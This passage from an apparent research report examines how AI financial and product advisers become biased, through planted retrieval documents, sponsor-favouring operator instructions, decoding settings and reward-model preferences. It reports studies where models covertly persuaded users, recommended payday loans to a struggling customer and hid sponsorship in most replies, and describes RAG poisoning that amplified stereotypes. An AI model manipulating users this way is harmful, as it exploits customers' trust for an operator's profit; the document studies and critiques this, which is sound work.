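A bank's or clinic's own collection is harder to reach than the open web, but an attacker who gets in can have a large effect. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested planted documents designed to bring out stereotypes and compared the answers with those from the original collection. The gender questions came from BBQ and concerned positive traits, such as being good at math. The age and race questions came from StereoSet, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers before and after the attack.

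| Model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% → 80% | 20% → 70% | 35% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% → 60% | 10% → 60% | 35% → 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5% → 53% | 5% → 50% | 25% → 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% → 80% | 20% → 90% | 30% → 55% |

The share also rose in every other comparison, including those about disability, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is much less certain. Most of the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth or one twentieth, which suggests each test had only 15 or 20 questions. With 15 questions, the rise from 33 to 80 percent would be from 5 stereotyped answers to 12, and the 95 percent intervals would be roughly 15 to 58 percent and 55 to 93 percent.

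The attack also assumed some influence over the search itself, which someone who could only add a document would not have. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few planted texts made a model give the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Another study they cite used planted text to make a recommendation system promote chosen items, which is closer to what a dishonest fund seller would want.

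### Operators with something to sell

An operator can bias the advice without breaking into the system. For example, an operator that sells investment funds can fill the collection with brochures for its own funds and leave out its rivals'. It can also raise the search scores of sponsored documents, with the same kind of adjustment that FARO uses to balance two sides, or instruct the model to prefer its own funds.

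In the linear model from the previous section, *R* = *sE* + *L* + ε, the collection and the ranking change *E*, the skew of the documents, while an instruction mainly changes *L*, the model's own lean. An auditor who examined only the retrieved documents could therefore find them balanced even though the advice favoured the sponsor.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared the effects of placement and instructions on which e-book 2,012 people chose to receive. They picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so about 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book without any promotion. The last column gives participants' average accuracy at identifying the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

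| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

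Instructions had a much larger effect than placement, and the labels did not significantly reduce it. But people in the placement groups could still see the other books, so a search that left out rival products might have a larger effect than placement did. People may also be more careful with their pensions than with a free book.

Models vary widely in how far they go along with the operator. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to help customers book flights, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. When choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.

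The instructions also produced an advice gap, although they did not tell the models to treat customers differently. Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of customers whose requests suggested they were well off, and to 48.6 percent of those who seemed disadvantaged. Wealthier customers can more easily afford the more expensive ticket, but that is a poor reason to recommend it.

When customers asked to book with a particular airline, many models brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about the flights in these replies, so a test that checked only for factual errors would have passed them all. But on average, 65 percent of the replies did not disclose the sponsorship.

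In a test closer to financial advice, Wu and colleagues had a customer in serious money trouble ask ten models for help. The models' instructions told them to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine models recommended the loans in at least 60 percent of their replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

An instruction to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations in many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini made more of them, often at rates above 90 percent. An operator therefore can't rely on such an instruction without testing it. All these results come from instructions alone, with no document search, and from models released before 2026.

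The experiments measure what would happen if operators gave such instructions, but they don't measure how often operators do so. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the documented practice is to keep ads separate from the advice. For example, ChatGPT can show ads below its answers on the Free and Go plans. The paper found no publicly documented system that openly auctions places inside the answer.

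But the conversation does influence which ads appear. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to interpret what the user wants across several messages. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to serve ads in AI Overviews, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an ad. A borrower who asked a lender's agent for advice would be getting it from a company that sells loans.

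Some assistants also often cite sites owned by the companies that make them. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared the sources for thousands of queries and found that AI Overviews used Google-owned sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary Google search did. In Tang and colleagues' first test, 27 percent of the citations from Baidu's Wenxin were to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. Neither finding proves that the companies acted out of self-interest, since a company's own pages may be easier for its software to read, and a video may be a good answer to many questions.

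### Why average scores can look normal

An embedder that favours men will probably do so on many questions, so a broad test has a good chance of detecting it. Someone who tilts the evidence for profit may care about only a few questions. Suppose that 20 of an adviser's 10,000 test questions ask which retirement fund to choose, and a change to the ranking moves the skew on those 20 from 0 to 1. The average skew over all 10,000 rises by only 0.002. An auditor who drew 200 questions at random would have about a 67 percent chance of drawing none of the 20.

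General tests of ability don't help much either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing chatbots to work ads into their replies lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2 percent. An auditor would do better to write many questions about choices that could earn someone money, such as funds, loans and supplements. Even then, finding that a model favours a product doesn't prove there is a deal, because models recommend some products more than others even without retrieval.

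### Defences and their limits

A source record lists who wrote each document, who added it, when, and whether anyone paid for it. If the system also saves the documents it used for each answer, an investigator can trace a strange recommendation back to the document that prompted it. On the open web, though, the author's name may be missing or misleading. Most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested reached the network's articles mainly through copies on other sites, and a filter based on a list of suspect accounts would miss those copies.

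An operator can restrict who may add documents and have a second person approve each one. This protects a private collection better than an AI search engine, which has to use pages written by strangers. It doesn't protect against a dishonest employee with permission to add documents, or against the operator.

Software can also judge the documents. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) has a model decide whether each search result is reliable enough to use before it chooses what to cite. The model relies on the text of the results and a library of lessons from earlier cases. But a paid article can read like an ordinary one, and its style can change. The March broadcast used ranked lists as its examples, and afterwards other formats became more common among promotional articles on Bilibili. The share with rankings in their titles fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent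 in September 2026. The network may have been avoiding detection, or its clients may have wanted something else. Either way, a filter trained on the old articles could miss the new ones. Tang and colleagues argue that defences also need to look at how accounts and platforms behave.

Wang and colleagues' defence varies the search slightly and combines the results. It then counts the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped statements in the documents and adds stronger fairness instructions if the counts are unbalanced. Counting requires knowing which stereotypes to look for, so the defence would not detect a collection that favoured one fund.

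Comparing answers with and without a source measures its influence directly. Suppose an adviser recommends a fund in 70 of 100 runs when a certain page is among its documents, and in 40 of 100 when it is not. The page appears to raise the recommendation rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The other documents have to stay the same, but they may change if the search is rerun each time. When Grossman and colleagues ran identical searches twice at the same moment, on average only 66 percent of the sources that AI Overviews cited in either run appeared in both.

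Copies also make this testing harder. One headline about anti-wrinkle products appeared, with small variations, 751 times on 215 of the network's accounts. Removing one such article may change nothing because another takes its place, so the tester has to remove the whole group. Even if the advice then changes, that doesn't prove the articles were biased, because removing a genuine warning about a drug would change the advice too.

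The operator controls the records, the collection and the instructions, so its clients can't rely on these defences against the operator. Clients can do a little themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But if the operator has kept a rival's cheaper fund out of the collection, a table the model builds from those documents will not include it.

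## How can sampling settings widen or hide a difference in advice?

Greedy decoding widened the advice gap in the opening example and hid it in a variation on that example. The effect depends on the sampling settings and on how evenly the model splits its probabilities.

### What temperature does to a preference

For every token that could come next, the model computes a score, *zᵢ*. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

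$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T} = \left[\frac{p_i(1)}{p_j(1)}\right]^{1/T}$$

In other words, temperature raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*.

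Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model picks "bonds" over "stocks" by 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 1.5² = 2.25, or about 69 to 31. At 0.2 they become 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or about 88 to 12. As the temperature approaches zero, the odds grow without limit and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks "bonds" every time. A temperature of 2 narrows the split to about 55 to 45, but no temperature makes "stocks" more likely than "bonds".

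Two other settings delete unlikely tokens before the software draws one. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

Top-p sampling can remove a minority answer altogether. Suppose a model gives a cautious fund a probability of 0.92 and a growth fund 0.08. With plain sampling, it would recommend the growth fund to about 80 of every 1,000 clients. With top-p set to 0.9, the cautious fund reaches the threshold by itself, so the model would recommend it to all 1,000.

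Now suppose those are the probabilities for women, and the probabilities for men are 0.88 and 0.12. For men, the cautious fund's probability is just below 0.9, so the model can still recommend either fund. Women get the cautious advice every time and men get it 88 percent of the time, so the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 12.

Temperature and top-p also interact. If a model gives two options probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a top-p of 0.85 keeps both at a temperature of 1, because neither reaches 85 percent alone. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.2, the more likely option rises to 88 percent and top-p removes the other.

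### The same gap at two levels

Suppose a system gives either cautious or growth advice, and the probability of cautious advice is 10 percentage points higher for women than for men. The table compares a case where the probabilities for both groups are close to 50% with one where cautious advice is more likely than growth advice for both groups. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Temperature | Gap if women are at 0.55 and men at 0.45 | Gap if women are at 0.75 and men at 0.65 |
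|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 46.3 | 3.9 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 |

When the model is nearly undecided, greedy decoding gives cautious advice to every woman and growth advice to every man. When the model leans towards caution for everybody, greedy decoding gives everybody the same advice, even though the model's probabilities for women and men still differ by 10 points. As the temperature falls in this second case, the gap in advice widens before it closes. An operator who lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would conclude that this makes the system less fair, while one who went straight to 0.2 would conclude that it makes the system fairer.

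Real clients differ in more than gender, which softens these extremes. For example, a model might advise nine types of client. For the men, the probability of cautious advice is 5 percent for the first type, 15 for the second, and so on up to 85, and for the women it is always 10 points higher. Sampling gives an average gap of 10 points. Greedy decoding gives men and women different advice only for the fifth type, where the probabilities are 45 and 55, so the average gap is one ninth, or about 11 points. The average is almost the same, but the whole difference now falls on one type of client, which an auditor who looked only at the average would miss.

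A result in *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) may reflect this kind of mixture. Switching an ordinary Qwen model from sampling to greedy decoding raised the female share of its outputs only from 78.6 to 81.7 percent. If every prompt had had the same 78.6 percent chance of a female output, and a single token had determined the gender, greedy decoding would have raised the share to 100 percent.

The table is exact only when a single token determines the advice. Most advice takes many tokens, and the software applies its settings to each one. Suppose an answer begins with "Put" 60 percent of the time and "Keep" 40 percent. After "Put", the model recommends growth 55 percent of the time. After "Keep", it recommends caution 95 percent of the time. Overall, the advice is cautious in 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 65 percent of cases. Greedy decoding still always recommends growth, because it picks the most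 likely option at each step.

At a temperature of 0.5, the one-token formula predicts cautious advice in 78 percent of cases, while working through the two steps gives 58 percent. The formula therefore works well for a yes or no or the name of a fund, but only roughly for a page of advice. Some systems avoid this discrepancy by comparing whole answers before choosing one.

### Early evidence on group gaps

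Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are now very old models. The models continued phrases such as "The man worked as", and the researchers counted how often the continuation was negative about the group mentioned. They generated 100 continuations of each phrase at each setting, with temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9.

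Differences between groups shrank as the temperature, top-k or top-p rose, as in the undecided case in the table, because the text about the better-treated groups got worse faster. At higher temperatures, GPT-2 wrote negative texts about both women and men more often. The share of negative texts rose from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for men, which narrowed the gap from 11 points to under 5.

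Some settings changed which group was treated better. GPT-2's texts treated Christians more favourably than Muslims when top-p was below about 0.65, and Muslims more favourably above that. Such a reversal can't happen in the two-fund table, where the women's advice is at least as cautious as the men's at every temperature. It requires more options or more tokens, as in open-ended text.

*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found disproportionately high bias ratios under greedy decoding, which also fits the undecided case. But in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), bias in the programs that four models wrote rose and fell irregularly with temperature, and no single setting minimised it for all four.

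### Strong preferences survive

A strong enough preference in a model persists at any ordinary temperature. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit between 0 and 9, in 1,000 separate conversations at each of three temperatures. It answered 7 every time at temperature 0, about 70 percent of the time at its default of 0.7, and about 40 percent at 1.5. An even choice would have given 10 percent. When asked to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, it picked Biden almost every time at temperature 0 and more than half the time at 1.5.

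The digits are a fair test of the power rule because the answer is a single token. If the other nine digits were equally likely, a 70 percent share at a temperature of 0.7 would fall to about 32 percent at 1.5. The actual figure was somewhat higher, perhaps because GPT-4o also favoured the digit 4, so the other nine were not equally likely.

Letting GPT-4o see its earlier answers reduced how often it picked 7 to about 10 percent, which changing the temperature could not do. This remedy suits random digits better than advice, because a model should not recommend a growth fund to a client asking about her pension just because it recommended a cautious one to the last three clients.

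A model's assumptions about the client can be just as persistent when the temperature changes. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models guess a user's demographics from questions that don't mention them. The most common guesses, such as male, White and urban, hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability in choices of travel destinations, restaurants and products. In the travel test, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, the five most likely destinations overlapped by 0.93 between repeats at a temperature of 0.2 and by 0.81 at a temperature of 1. Rare destinations varied more between repeats. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama agreed on the most likely destination for only 30 percent of traveller profiles.

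The researchers had the models write out a list of probabilities instead of choosing a destination, so temperature directly affected the wording of the list and only indirectly affected the preferences in it. The results may therefore look steadier than they would have if the models had recommended a destination many times.

### When noise looks like bias

Two other studies appear to disagree about temperature, but randomness may explain much of what they found. *DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) tested eight open models on 1,000 school maths questions while they played different personas, such as a female or an Asian American assistant. A score of 100 means the persona made no difference to accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B scored 76.9 at a temperature of 0.2, 53.5 at 0.6 and 58.2 at 1, while Mistral 7B rose from 70.1 at 0.2 to 75.8 at 1. Yin and Huang found no clear pattern across the models.

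The study's design could easily have hidden a difference. Its score counts any accuracy above or below the baseline persona's, so random variation looks like bias. The researchers also took the most common of three answers, which partly cancels the effect of a high temperature. With two options, for example, a 60/40 preference becomes about 65/35. Maths questions have one right answer, unlike questions about how much risk to take.

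Pandey and Chhetri (2026) asked seven models how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, with stereotyped statements about Nepali society and with statements that contradicted them. In 405 pairs of statements, the share in which a model agreed more with the stereotype rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1. It also rose with top-p, from 0.364 at a setting of 0.3 to 0.414 at 0.85 and above.

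They conclude that higher temperature amplifies explicit bias, but added randomness could also explain the results. Models that rated every statement at random would prefer the stereotype in about half the pairs, so randomness alone pushes a share of 0.36 upwards. It would also increase the average strength of the biased preferences, which rose from 25 to 27 points. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to average many ratings of each statement and check whether the averages changed with temperature.

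Pandey and Chhetri also had the models complete the beginnings of the stereotyped sentences. The share of stereotyped completions stayed between 0.74 and 0.755 at every temperature, which they take as a sign of deeply embedded bias. These shares deserve little weight because they are inconsistent with the average similarity the paper reports, about 0.22. A completion counted as stereotyped only if its similarity to the original sentence was above 0.7, so if three quarters had passed, the average would have been at least 0.5.

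### Advice to the same person twice

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current advisers. It starts from the fact that people answer questions about risk inconsistently. In an American government survey, the same people answered the same question in 2007 and 2009, choosing from four answers that ranged from substantial risk to none. In 2009, 41 percent chose a different answer than they had in 2007.

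The researchers took 800 of these households and built two prompts for each. Both prompts gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. One added the household's risk answer from 2007, and the other added its answer from 2009. Seven models then recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. For the first 200 households, they sent each prompt twice to measure how much the advice varied by chance. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

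| Model | 2007 answer against 2009 answer, all households | Only households that changed their answer | Identical prompt, sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

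Chance therefore explains very little of the change. Rewording the prompt in three ways also made little difference. The financial crisis fell between the two surveys and may have changed some people's minds. So Bakshi and colleagues repeated the test with 171 people in Switzerland and Germany who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still moved by 11 to 18 points.

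They then sent the prompts for the first 100 households again at temperature 0. The average change for these households ranged from 12.1 to 17.6 points across models, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 at the default settings. No model's average shifted by more than 0.6 points, and none of the shifts was statistically detectable. The power rule predicts this result when the input largely determines the answer. If a model's answer is almost always 40 percent after one risk answer and 65 after the other, there is little randomness for a lower temperature to remove.

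Whether the models react too strongly is harder to settle. An adviser should pay attention to what clients say about risk, and some of them really had changed their minds. Bakshi and colleagues borrow a formula from the theory of psychological tests for how far an unreliable answer should move an adviser's estimate of the client's true attitude:

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the two surveys (0.47), and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict (0.21). The result is 0.33, so a change of one level in the answer should move the estimate by a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

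That figure assumes that each model, when told that the answer is very reliable, responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude. It also depends on the reliability, ρ. If ρ were 0.8, higher than for any single question the researchers know of, the advice would have moved only 1.08 to 1.5 times as far as it should.

The researchers tried to fix this by changing the prompt. A note saying that such answers are unreliable made most of the models' advice more stable, but it also raised the average stock share recommended to clients who wanted no risk at all from 4 to 22 percent. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better. When a client said that a changed answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 without the question, and it still changed when clients confirmed their new answers. But the researchers scripted the clients' replies,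 and real clients may answer less clearly.

### What this does and doesn't say about group bias

The profiles did not include gender or race, so the study did not measure gaps in advice between men and women or between racial groups. Its main figure is the average size of the change, regardless of direction. If half the households moved up 15 points and half moved down 15, that figure would be 15 points, despite no overall shift towards stocks or bonds.

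The study found that advice to clients under 40 moved by 20.4 points on average, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people had changed their answers more often (53 percent against 34 percent among all the households that qualified for the study). Each change also affected the advice more for younger clients, because the models capped the stock share for older clients whatever they said. Less wealthy households also received less stable advice, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, income and education.

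Something similar could happen between women and men if women's answers to risk questions were less consistent than men's. A matched-pair test that kept the risk answer fixed would not detect it.

The check at temperature 0 is even weaker evidence about gender. Changing the risk answer moves the advice by 24 to 35 points, far more than a single word like "woman" usually does. A model could react to the risk answer equally strongly at every temperature and still assign nearly equal probability to 60 and 70 percent for a man and a woman who give the same answer. Greedy decoding could then turn a small difference in those probabilities into a large difference in advice. Testing this would require changing the client's gender at several temperatures, which none of the studies described here did for advice from current models.

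### Settings that have no effect

Some of the models may not have run at temperature 0. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k for that model returns an error. Yet Bakshi and colleagues got a readable answer to all 1,400 of their temperature-0 requests, including those for Claude Sonnet 5.5. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service silently ignores these settings for the preceding model. If it handled Sonnet 5.5 the same way, that model produced its "temperature 0" answers at its default settings.

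Other providers have similar restrictions. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores all three settings, according to Google's documentation. The audit used a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models generally allow none of these settings. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that some providers may not apply temperature to reasoning models. Their comparison of identical prompts avoids this problem because it used the default settings throughout, so it is the better evidence that chance did not cause the changes in advice.

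Many companies that build an adviser on a recent commercial model therefore can't choose between greedy decoding and sampling. Even a provider that lets them lower the temperature may advise against it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Companies that run an open model on their own computers can still choose freely. An auditor who asks for temperature 0 and receives an answer can't assume that the system used greedy decoding.

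### Whether an adviser should sample

Greedy decoding is appealing for advice because, in principle, identical messages get identical answers, whether they come from two clients or from one client who asks twice. Sampling loses this consistency, but it keeps small differences in probability from becoming large differences in advice.

Whether sampling or greedy decoding is better depends on whether there is a right answer and which answer the model favours. Suppose the right advice is to see a doctor, and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 for men and 0.85 for women. Sampling gives the wrong advice to 5 percent of men and 15 percent of women, while greedy decoding gives everybody the right advice. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, greedy decoding would give every man the right advice and every woman the wrong advice. Sampling would give the wrong advice to 45 percent of men and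 55 percent of women, which is more equal but still far too many errors. In that case, the operator needs a better model or better documents more than a different temperature.

In the opening example, there may be no single right share to hold in stocks, and the model gave 60 and 70 percent nearly equal probability for both clients. Greedy decoding gives each client only the more probable number, without showing how close the probabilities were. Telling both clients that anything from 60 to 70 percent is reasonable would reflect the model's probabilities more accurately and give the man and the woman the same advice.

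## What changes when a system compares many possible answers or writes them out of order?

Greedy decoding can miss the more likely advice because it commits to one token at a time, as in the "Put" or "Keep" example. Some systems avoid this by comparing several answers before they return one. A newer kind of model doesn't write from left to right.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps several unfinished answers. At each step the software extends all of them by possible next tokens, multiplies in the new probabilities and keeps only the most probable, up to a set number called the beam width. With a width of two, it would keep both "Put" (0.6) and "Keep" (0.4) and then compare what follows. "Keep" followed by caution has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and "Put" followed by growth has 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The system therefore recommends caution, while greedy decoding with the same model recommends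 growth.

Recommender systems built on language models often use beam search to pick products from a catalogue. The model writes a product's name token by token, and the software blocks any token that would not continue a name in the catalogue. The score of a name *y* is

$$S(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_k \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

where *x* is the prompt, including the customer's earlier purchases, and |*y*| is the number of tokens in the name. Adding logarithms ranks names in the same order as multiplying probabilities.

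The search can still discard a good product early. *BEAR* (2026) reports that beam search with a width of ten dropped most of the correct products whose full names would have ranked among the top five or ten. The search could likewise drop a fund at the first token of its name because the fund's firm has an unusual name.

### Short names and padded names

A name's score is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. These logarithms are never above zero, so every uncertain token lowers the score. This would be harmless if the model's probabilities were accurate, because the score would then reflect how likely the customer was to want each product. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LBR* that a recommender using this score picked products with short names much more often than customers' actual choices warranted. They warn that this could push sellers towards unnaturally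 short titles.

The usual remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens, which can favour names padded with predictable words. Suppose one of two candidate funds has a name ending in "Class A". No other fund in the catalogue has a name that starts the same way, so the model gives those last two tokens a probability of 1.

| | Fund 1 | Fund 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 1, 1 |
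| Product | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Sum of logarithms | −2.30 | −2.53 |
| Sum divided by number of tokens | −0.77 | −0.51 |

The first fund is more probable, but the second scores higher after the division because its two certain tokens leave its sum unchanged while raising its token count from three to five.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Matters*, call these "ghost tokens". They are common. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 56 to 73 percent of the tokens in product titles from four Amazon categories did nothing to narrow down the product.

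Bao and colleagues first planned to leave ghost tokens out of the length count, but the remaining lengths were so similar that they stopped dividing by length altogether. Beam search also tends to fill a list with near-duplicates such as "PlayStation 3" and "PlayStation 4". To address this, their method, D3, adds scores from a second model that has learned from purchases and never sees the products' names. The table shows how often the ten recommended products included the one the customer went on to review.

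| Category | Original decoding | No division | Second model only | Both (D3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 6.10% | 7.32% | 6.59% | 7.67% |
| Toys | 9.65% | 10.06% | 9.75% | 10.25% |
| Books | 3.08% | 3.09% | 3.53% | 3.54% |

Removing the division helped most with video games and did almost nothing for books. Bao and colleagues also used the second model to raise the scores of only one category, and the system then recommended that category more often. An operator could use the same method to promote its own funds.

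Li and colleagues object that removing the division brings back the preference for short names. Their correction, LBR, gives each token a weight that depends on how many tokens the catalogue allowed at that point:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k \log P(y_k \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}{\sum_k \mu_k}, \qquad \mu_k = \log_2(\text{number of allowed tokens})$$

A token with no alternative has a weight of log₂ 1 = 0, so padding adds nothing to either sum. If each uncertain token in the example is one of four possibilities, the first fund scores −0.77 and the second −0.84, so the first again ranks higher.

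LBR also corrects for the extra attention the model gives to products with long names when it reads a customer's history. Most of the improvement came from the new score. The recommender for toys was graded on a measure that gives more credit the higher the right product appears in the top five. Its result rose from 0.0123 to 0.0192 with the new score alone, to 0.0130 with the attention correction alone, and to 0.0195 with both. The mix of short and long names in its recommendations also came closer to the mix customers chose. The corrected system still put the right toy in its top five only about 3 percent of the time.

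Length bias skews advice towards certain products. It creates an advice gap only if the products that suit one group tend to have longer or more padded names than those that suit another.

### Majority voting

A system can also generate several complete answers and return one of them. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) lists majority voting and selection by a judging model as common ways to choose.

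With two options and an odd number of answers *n*, an option that the model picks with probability *p* wins the vote with probability

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a model gives an answer 60 percent of the time, that answer wins a vote among five answers about 68 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 about 85 percent of the time. The table applies this calculation to the two cases used earlier for temperature and shows the gap in percentage points.

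| Answers per vote | Gap if cautious advice has probability 0.55 for women and 0.45 for men | Gap if it has 0.75 for women and 0.65 for men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| 25 | 38.5 | 5.7 |

Voting therefore changes the gap in much the same way as a lower temperature. But voting counts final recommendations, so an early word can't commit it to one recommendation. In the "Put" or "Keep" example, the cautious recommendation would win 76 percent of five-answer votes.

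When the advice is a number, a system can average its answers instead. This removes most of the chance variation and, unlike greedy decoding in the opening example, doesn't widen the gap.

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) provide the direct evidence on voting and social bias in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*. They gave three older models 2,118 ambiguous questions from BBQ, where "unknown" is always correct, and compared one reasoned answer with the most common answer among four. Diff-Bias uses the same percentage scale as earlier.

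| Model | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", vote | Diff-Bias, one answer | Diff-Bias, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4% | 46.1% | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.9% | 79.1% | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4% | 83.0% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Voting made almost no difference. It removes answers that a model gives only occasionally, so it can't correct a stereotype that the model follows most of the time on a given question. GPT-3.5's answers became slightly more stereotyped, though a change that small may be due to chance.

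Adding a critic helped more. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini checked the first copy's reasoning, partly for assumptions based on stereotypes, and the first copy then revised its answer. This raised the share of "unknown" answers from 77.9 to 93.5 percent. With the more biased GPT-3.5 as the critic, the share rose only to 80.6 percent.

### The best of several answers

In best-of-*n* selection, a reward model scores *n* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This can make a rare answer common, which voting can't. If a share *p* of the drafts have some feature, and the reward model always prefers drafts that have it, the chance that the returned answer has it is

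$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a language model treats women and men identically, and 10 percent of its drafts for each recommend the cautious fund. A reward model then picks the highest-scoring of five drafts for each client. If it scores cautious drafts higher for women and growth drafts higher for men, 41 percent of women and practically no men will receive the cautious advice, a gap that comes entirely from the reward model.

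No real preference is likely to be that strict, but Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found a mild one. They had a widely used type of reward model score the same answers under two versions of a prompt that differed only in gender or race. Some of the prompts asked for health advice. On average, answers written for the male version scored 0.38 points higher under the male version than under the female one. Answers written for the female version also scored higher under the male version, by 0.09 points.

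These numbers combine two effects. One is a constant bonus of about 0.24 points for any answer scored under the male prompt. It doesn't affect which draft best-of-*n* selects, because all the drafts being compared are for the same client. The other is a bonus of about 0.15 points for answers scored under the prompt they were written for (0.09 for race). This favours drafts tailored to the client's gender, so it can change the selection, and would do so more often when the drafts' other scores are close. Demir and colleagues were studying training and measured the bonus without running best-of-*n*.

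The direct evidence on best-of-*n* concerns style. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) used four reward models to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B, and the share of chosen answers containing bold text or lists rose with *n* for all four. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to rely less on features such as length and confidence. The answers it then selected were less wordy and less flattering, and their judged quality stayed about the same. Flattery matters in advice because a reward model may select the draft that agrees with a client who is set on putting everything into one cryptocurrency.

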